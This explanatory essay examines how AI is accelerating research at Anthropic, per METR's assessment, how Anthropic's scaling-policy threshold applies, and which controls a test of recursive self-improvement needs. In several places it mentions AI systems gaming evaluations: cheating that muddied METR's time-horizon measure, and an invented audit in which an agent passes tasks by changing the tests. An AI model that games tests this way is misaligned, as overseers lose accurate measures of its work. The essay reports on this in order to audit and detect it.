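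A baseline that mixes a slow period with a fast one can make later progress look like a new acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 20 in the third. The third year's rise is 1.33 times the average of the first two, even though the pace was the same in the second and third years. If the pace had tripled after the first year instead of doubling, the ratio would be 1.5, and any further acceleration in the third year would raise it more. METR lists an unusually slow start, from 2023 to 2025, among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

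Then there is the question of which abilities the index covers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI makes the same reservation about the three measures that had sped up, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models hard on exactly these subjects, since a program can reward correct answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little early data. An index can therefore double its pace while progress on judging a research idea, say, continues as before. (METR's time horizons might have provided a second measure, but cheating had made them hard to interpret.)

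### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, but that its fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more.

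If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. In that case, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is less than the doubling in overall pace.

Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%, because Anthropic removed the reasoning from the public version. Ajeya Cotra points this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full report. She instead asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the company's pace:

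1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve *more* than twice as fast to double the total. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra assumes a factor of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, so by 4 to 9 times.
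3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for months takes a still larger speed-up, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report, but the agreement means little because both numbers are very uncertain.

 

The rough calculation also depends on its assumptions. Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's uplift of 2.83 into an overall speed-up of 1.77. With Cotra's first two steps and an even split between compute and algorithms, the same uplift makes algorithms improve 1.68 times as fast and gives an overall speed-up of only 1.34. Nobody has measured which formula is right for AI research, so we can't yet reliably infer how fast a company is progressing from its researchers' speed, or the reverse.

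Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, objects to calling this recursive self-improvement without qualification. He distinguishes *weak* recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from *strong* recursion, in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Iron was weakly recursive, since iron tools helped smiths produce more and better iron. Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion, but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. If Anthropic's models improve fastest on well-specified tasks, he suspects that people are very often the ones specifying them.

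METR's interviews support Ball on the facts, since staff described AI mostly as an assistant. The disagreement is about how much this matters. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that such a speed-up could contribute to the same dangers. Ball's distinction is useful for measurement because it clarifies what has improved faster. The 1.9 figure describes Anthropic's researchers, computers and models together, so crediting it to Claude alone would be a mistake.

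Ball's other objection concerns *inference compute*, the computing power a company uses to run its models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's engineering, data generation and analysis also run on inference compute, which Ball says every leading company has expanded enormously since the baseline period. Running more AI on research problems is how AI would speed research up, so the objection doesn't refute METR, but it matters for judging whether the system has become better or merely larger. Ren and colleagues define capability by comparing versions within a fixed budget. If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending ten times as much on running its models, it would have made less progress per dollar. METR had data on what Anthropic's agents spend on inference, which may contain an answer, but the public can't see it.

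The missing evidence is a problem for both supporters and critics. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

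METR has some independence from AI companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its judgement is therefore worth more than Anthropic's own would be, but it doesn't replace data that others could analyse.

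### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration has practical consequences, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026. The company meets the threshold if

1. it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and
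2. the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described Anthropic as "well short of" a sustained doubling in its pace of development due to AI. In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more. Anthropic still treated the doubling threshold as unmet in early November, when its filing to go public said the company "may imminently meet" it.

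METR thinks Anthropic's public statements were too cautious. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

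Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration too. The strongest support for her reading is the word "expects" in the first condition. Anthropic measures 1.9, sees no obvious obstacle ahead and writes that it may imminently reach 2, so it already seems to expect a doubling.

However, the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, whereas METR compares the present with an average over a longer period, which can only be the same or lower. The second condition is also open to interpretation. If AI only has to have caused most of the increase, METR's 80% satisfies it. If AI alone must double the pace, as the April wording suggests, 1.67 falls short.

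Kwa objects instead that a threshold of this kind leaves out compute growth. In his example, researchers become 3.52 times as productive while compute grows eightfold over two years. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached 2. A company could therefore see most of that speedup before it crossed the threshold.

On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

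## What a test of self-improvement has to control

A self-improving system smaller than a whole company is easier to test, because the tester can keep the seed system and rerun it as often as needed. In two experiments on this smaller scale from late 2026, language models with fixed weights play games, and only what the system has saved carries over from one round to the next.

### Learning from saved tools and notes

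Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested language models on chess, small-board Go and Hex, and the dungeon game NetHack. In the board games, each of 20 rounds has three steps:

1. The agent plays training games. Every game starts in a fresh context, so the agent has only its saved tools, strategies and notes.
2. The same model reads the records of these games, with feedback on its moves, and revises what it has saved.
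3. The agent plays held-out games that it never reviews, some against opponents of the same strength as in training and some against stronger ones.

Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain on held-out games per unit of learning cost:

plasticity = (score after learning − score before) / cost of learning

The cost includes the training games and all revisions, even rejected ones. The main figure covers only the period until a fitted curve reaches 90% of its total rise, because further spending would lower the result. The table shows scores from the harder of two chess settings, and plasticity in points per $1,000 across the three board games.

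| Model | Chess, at the start | Chess, last five rounds | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 36.9% | 298 |

Fable 5 played best, but Sol gained about as many points in chess and learned at a much lower cost. Claude Opus 4.8 had a plasticity of 14, and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable gain. Progress against stronger opponents was generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, for example, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents of training strength and from 0% to 50% against stronger ones. Each starting chess score comes from only 12 games, so its standard error can be as large as 14 points.

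Plasticity also depends on things other than learning. If a provider halved its prices, its model's plasticity would double. An agent that started at 90% would always score zero, because the measure excludes gains below 10 points.

### Why saved material fails to help

For each mistake in a game, Singh and colleagues asked whether the agent had saved anything that addressed the mistake, whether it used what it had saved, and whether the mistake happened anyway. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made these judgments, and any claim that the agent had used something it saved needed evidence from the logs.

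Using saved material isn't by itself evidence of improvement. In chess, Luna ignored its saved material in about 98% of the decisions where some of it was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 87%. Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol ignored it in only 2% to 6% and made fewer mistakes, but 83% to 99% of the mistakes they did make happened while they were using relevant material. In Go, Opus 4.8 raised its share of decisions with successful reuse from about 60% to 93%, while its score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

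Notes can accumulate without effect, as they did for GPT-5.5. Its notes and code checks forbade a certain early capture in chess, and it kept adding more such rules. But it continued to make the capture because it took moves from its list of prepared openings before the checks ran. Luna's notes eventually included an instruction to play the first legal move listed, and it once lost a knight by following it.

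The experiment doesn't show how much the agents learned from playing. Sol chose its first moves itself, but after one round it had written a chess program, and later versions of that program chose its moves. A model that has read about chess programs could probably write one without playing a single game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the value of experience from the value of extra computation. They suggest a control in which the agent gets the same budget for revisions but no feedback.

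### Right answers without evidence

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) uses the game Outer Wilds, in which a player explores a small solar system until its sun explodes after about 22 minutes. The world then resets, and the player keeps only what they have learned. GPT-6.1 Sol played eight episodes and kept notes. After each episode, Yu and Tian counted the places it had reached and the clues it had found, and asked it 164 questions about the world. For each answer, it had to cite the moment in its recordings when it learned the fact. Two judge models checked the answers and the evidence, so some entries below are ranges.

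| | After episode 3 | After episode 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34–35 | 44 |
| Correct answers supported by the cited evidence | 21–25 | 26–30 |
| Places reached | 44 | 57 |
| Clues found | 9 | 9 |
| Notes stored | 618 | 1,046 |

The share of questions the agent answered correctly rose from 14.6% after the first episode to 26.8% after the last, but the share of those correct answers that the evidence supported fell from 75–79% to 59–68%. The agent found no new clues after the third episode, though it kept reaching new places. Looking only at answers, only at clues or only at notes would each have led to a different conclusion about its progress.

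An unsupported answer may be a guess, but the model may also know the game from its training data, or it may have learned the fact while playing and cited the wrong moment. The judges also had no reference descriptions of what things in the game look like. Asking the model the same questions before it played, without requiring evidence, would show how much it already knew.

The experiment is small, with one run per condition. The judges were the same two models that Yu and Tian tested as players, and nobody compared their verdicts with human judgments. The result shows that the three measures can diverge, but not how often they do.

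### Eight controls

Both experiments keep the language model fixed, and Singh and colleagues also use held-out games, harder opponents and a record of costs. These precautions, together with the problems the experiments leave open, suggest eight controls. Each one excludes a particular false claim:

| Control | False claim it excludes |
|---|---|
| Give the seed system the same compute per task | The new version is better, when it only spends more on each task |
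| Make equally many independent changes to the seed and pick the best in the same way | The system learned from earlier rounds, when it only had many tries |
| Use the same base model in both versions | The system improved itself, when a developer supplied a better model |
| Test on new tasks, including harder ones | The system is more capable, when it has only fitted the tasks it practised on |
| Remove the acquired notes and tools | They made the difference, when the system ignored them |
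| Read the transcripts for cheating | The system solves more tasks, when it only passes more tests |
| Report cost beside score | The improvement is worth having, when it costs more than it returns |
| Report losses beside gains | The system kept its old abilities, when it exchanged some for new ones |

Independent tries matter because a loop can appear to make progress when it makes none. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates that a loop testing 99 useless changes would still accept 4.2 of them on average, if errors in the scores are independent. *SEAR* (2026) cites work that attributes a substantial part of agents' apparent self-improvement to lucky draws. Statistical acceptance tests reduce such errors, and in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) they cut false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero. However,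 a real improvement that passes such a test might still have been found without learning from earlier rounds.

New tasks should differ from the practice tasks in more than wording. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on examples, difficulty levels and tasks that the system never saw while it was changing. It uses games, which can supply fresh examples at a chosen difficulty. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) adds that familiar settings may test what a model already knew, so some tasks should have rules that are new to the model.

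Testing whether memory helps takes more than one comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing at least three versions, including one with no memory, and cites work that also tests raw records of earlier attempts. Comparing summaries with raw records shows whether summarising the experience helped. It may not, since *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) finds that agents rely on raw records but often overlook or misread condensed notes.

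The software that manages the memory may affect the score. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore also tests its system with the neutral memory it had before learning. On four models, the software had no measurable effect at that point, so the later gains came from what the system had learned. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests a copy of the memory at each stage so that the test doesn't add to the original.

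The effect of a removal can be small. When Yang and colleagues withheld the records of earlier editing sessions from their SelfSearch agents, average success fell by 2.1 percentage points with GPT models and 2.9 with DeepSeek models, or about three tasks out of 120 in each case. The chess program that Sol wrote had an entry that ruled out one losing move in one position. When Singh and colleagues removed that entry, the program played the move again. This shows that the entry worked, but it helps only when the same position recurs.

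A test that counts the problems a model can no longer solve after training also needs to measure how many an unchanged model appears to lose through noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with one answer per problem each time. It appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9. Most of these changes came from how the server grouped requests. With 128 answers per problem, the model appeared to gain none and lose 1. Real losses can still be large. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, trained versions lost between 88 and 106, compared with 8 for the unchanged model.

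### Comparison with the survey's protocol

In a July 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues recommend that studies report starting performance, performance after a fixed improvement budget, scores for every round, results on held-out tasks, any drop in performance on tasks the system could previously solve, and costs, including human help. Elsewhere they recommend removal tests and a final judge different from the one that guided the changes.

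The survey's reporting list covers held-out tasks, losses and costs, but it doesn't include a comparison with a seed system given equal compute per task or with independent attempts without learning. Fixing the improving system's budget doesn't show what the same money would have achieved without self-improvement. The list also omits reading transcripts, although the survey warns about reward hacking.

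In other respects, the survey is more demanding than the eight controls. It calls for reporting every round, which would reveal a case like Opus 5's, where performance at Go improved substantially and then dropped sharply in the last round because of an error in one of the model's tools. It also calls for reporting human help, which matters for projects like ollie_'s, where the builder intervened during the runs. Finally, it calls for several independent runs, since one successful run may be luck.

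Few studies meet these standards. Zihan Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% reported results on tasks that were not used for selection, and only 22% tested the outcomes of two or more complete runs. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. An AI assistant did most of the classifying and made many errors. In a random sample that people classified, the first two figures were lower, at 45% and 14%.

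### From "40% to 55%" to what is left

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent has improved itself from 40% to 55%. The agent made 50 versions of itself and kept the one with the highest score on 200 tasks. An auditor then applies the controls one after another, with these invented results:

| Conditions | Comparison system | Final version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
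| 1,000 new tasks of the same kind | 40% | 51% | 11 points |
| Same language model in both | 43% | 51% | 8 points |
| Same compute per task | 46% | 51% | 5 points |
| Cheating counts as failure | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| Comparison with the best of 50 independent changes | 48% | 49% | 1 point |

Four points of the measured gain disappear because the agent had picked its best version using the same 200 tasks. Another three came from a newer language model that the company installed halfway through the run. The final version also used three times as much compute per task as the seed, which gains three points when given the same amount. Transcripts show that the final version passed 2% of the tasks by changing the tests.

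The final version still scores three points higher than the seed. This gain depends on the notes and tools it acquired, since it scores 46% without them. But 50 independent changes to the seed, made with the same total budget, produce a version that scores 48%, one point lower than the final version. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so there is no good evidence that learning from earlier rounds helped.

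The final version solves 80 tasks that the seed misses and fails 50 that the seed solves. When the auditor runs the seed twice, about 40 tasks go from solved to failed and about 40 go from failed to solved, so most of the 50 failures are probably noise. On a set of harder tasks, both systems score 12%.

The run cost $6,000. If each solved task is worth $10, solving three more tasks per hundred brings in an extra $30, so the run pays for itself after 20,000 tasks. The company can claim only a small gain on one kind of task, from a single run. None of these comparisons tests whether the agent has become better at improving itself.

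How much each cause contributes depends on the order in which the auditor makes the changes. If the auditor had given the seed more compute before giving it the new language model, compute might have accounted for four points and the model for two, instead of three each. The three-point difference under equal conditions would be the same.

### Values and untested situations

Even with these controls, evaluators must decide what to value. If the final version can do more formatting fixes but fewer security repairs than the seed, a firm might reasonably prefer the seed. Yu and Tian's scoring also reflects a choice about what to value. They give one point for a correct answer with evidence, subtract one for a correct answer without it, and give zero for a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's correct answers nearly doubled, but its score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 according to one judge and rose from 8.5 to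 9.8 according to the other. The penalty discourages unsupported claims, but an agent without evidence scores higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one.

The controls also cannot show how a system will perform outside the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity in the board games, but its average NetHack score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. Only Claude Opus 5.5 made a clear gain in NetHack, rising from about 2,000 to 6,000. Without NetHack, Sol would have looked like the most efficient learner overall. A firm can reduce this uncertainty by running the seed and the new version side by side on its own recent work, but its future work may be different.
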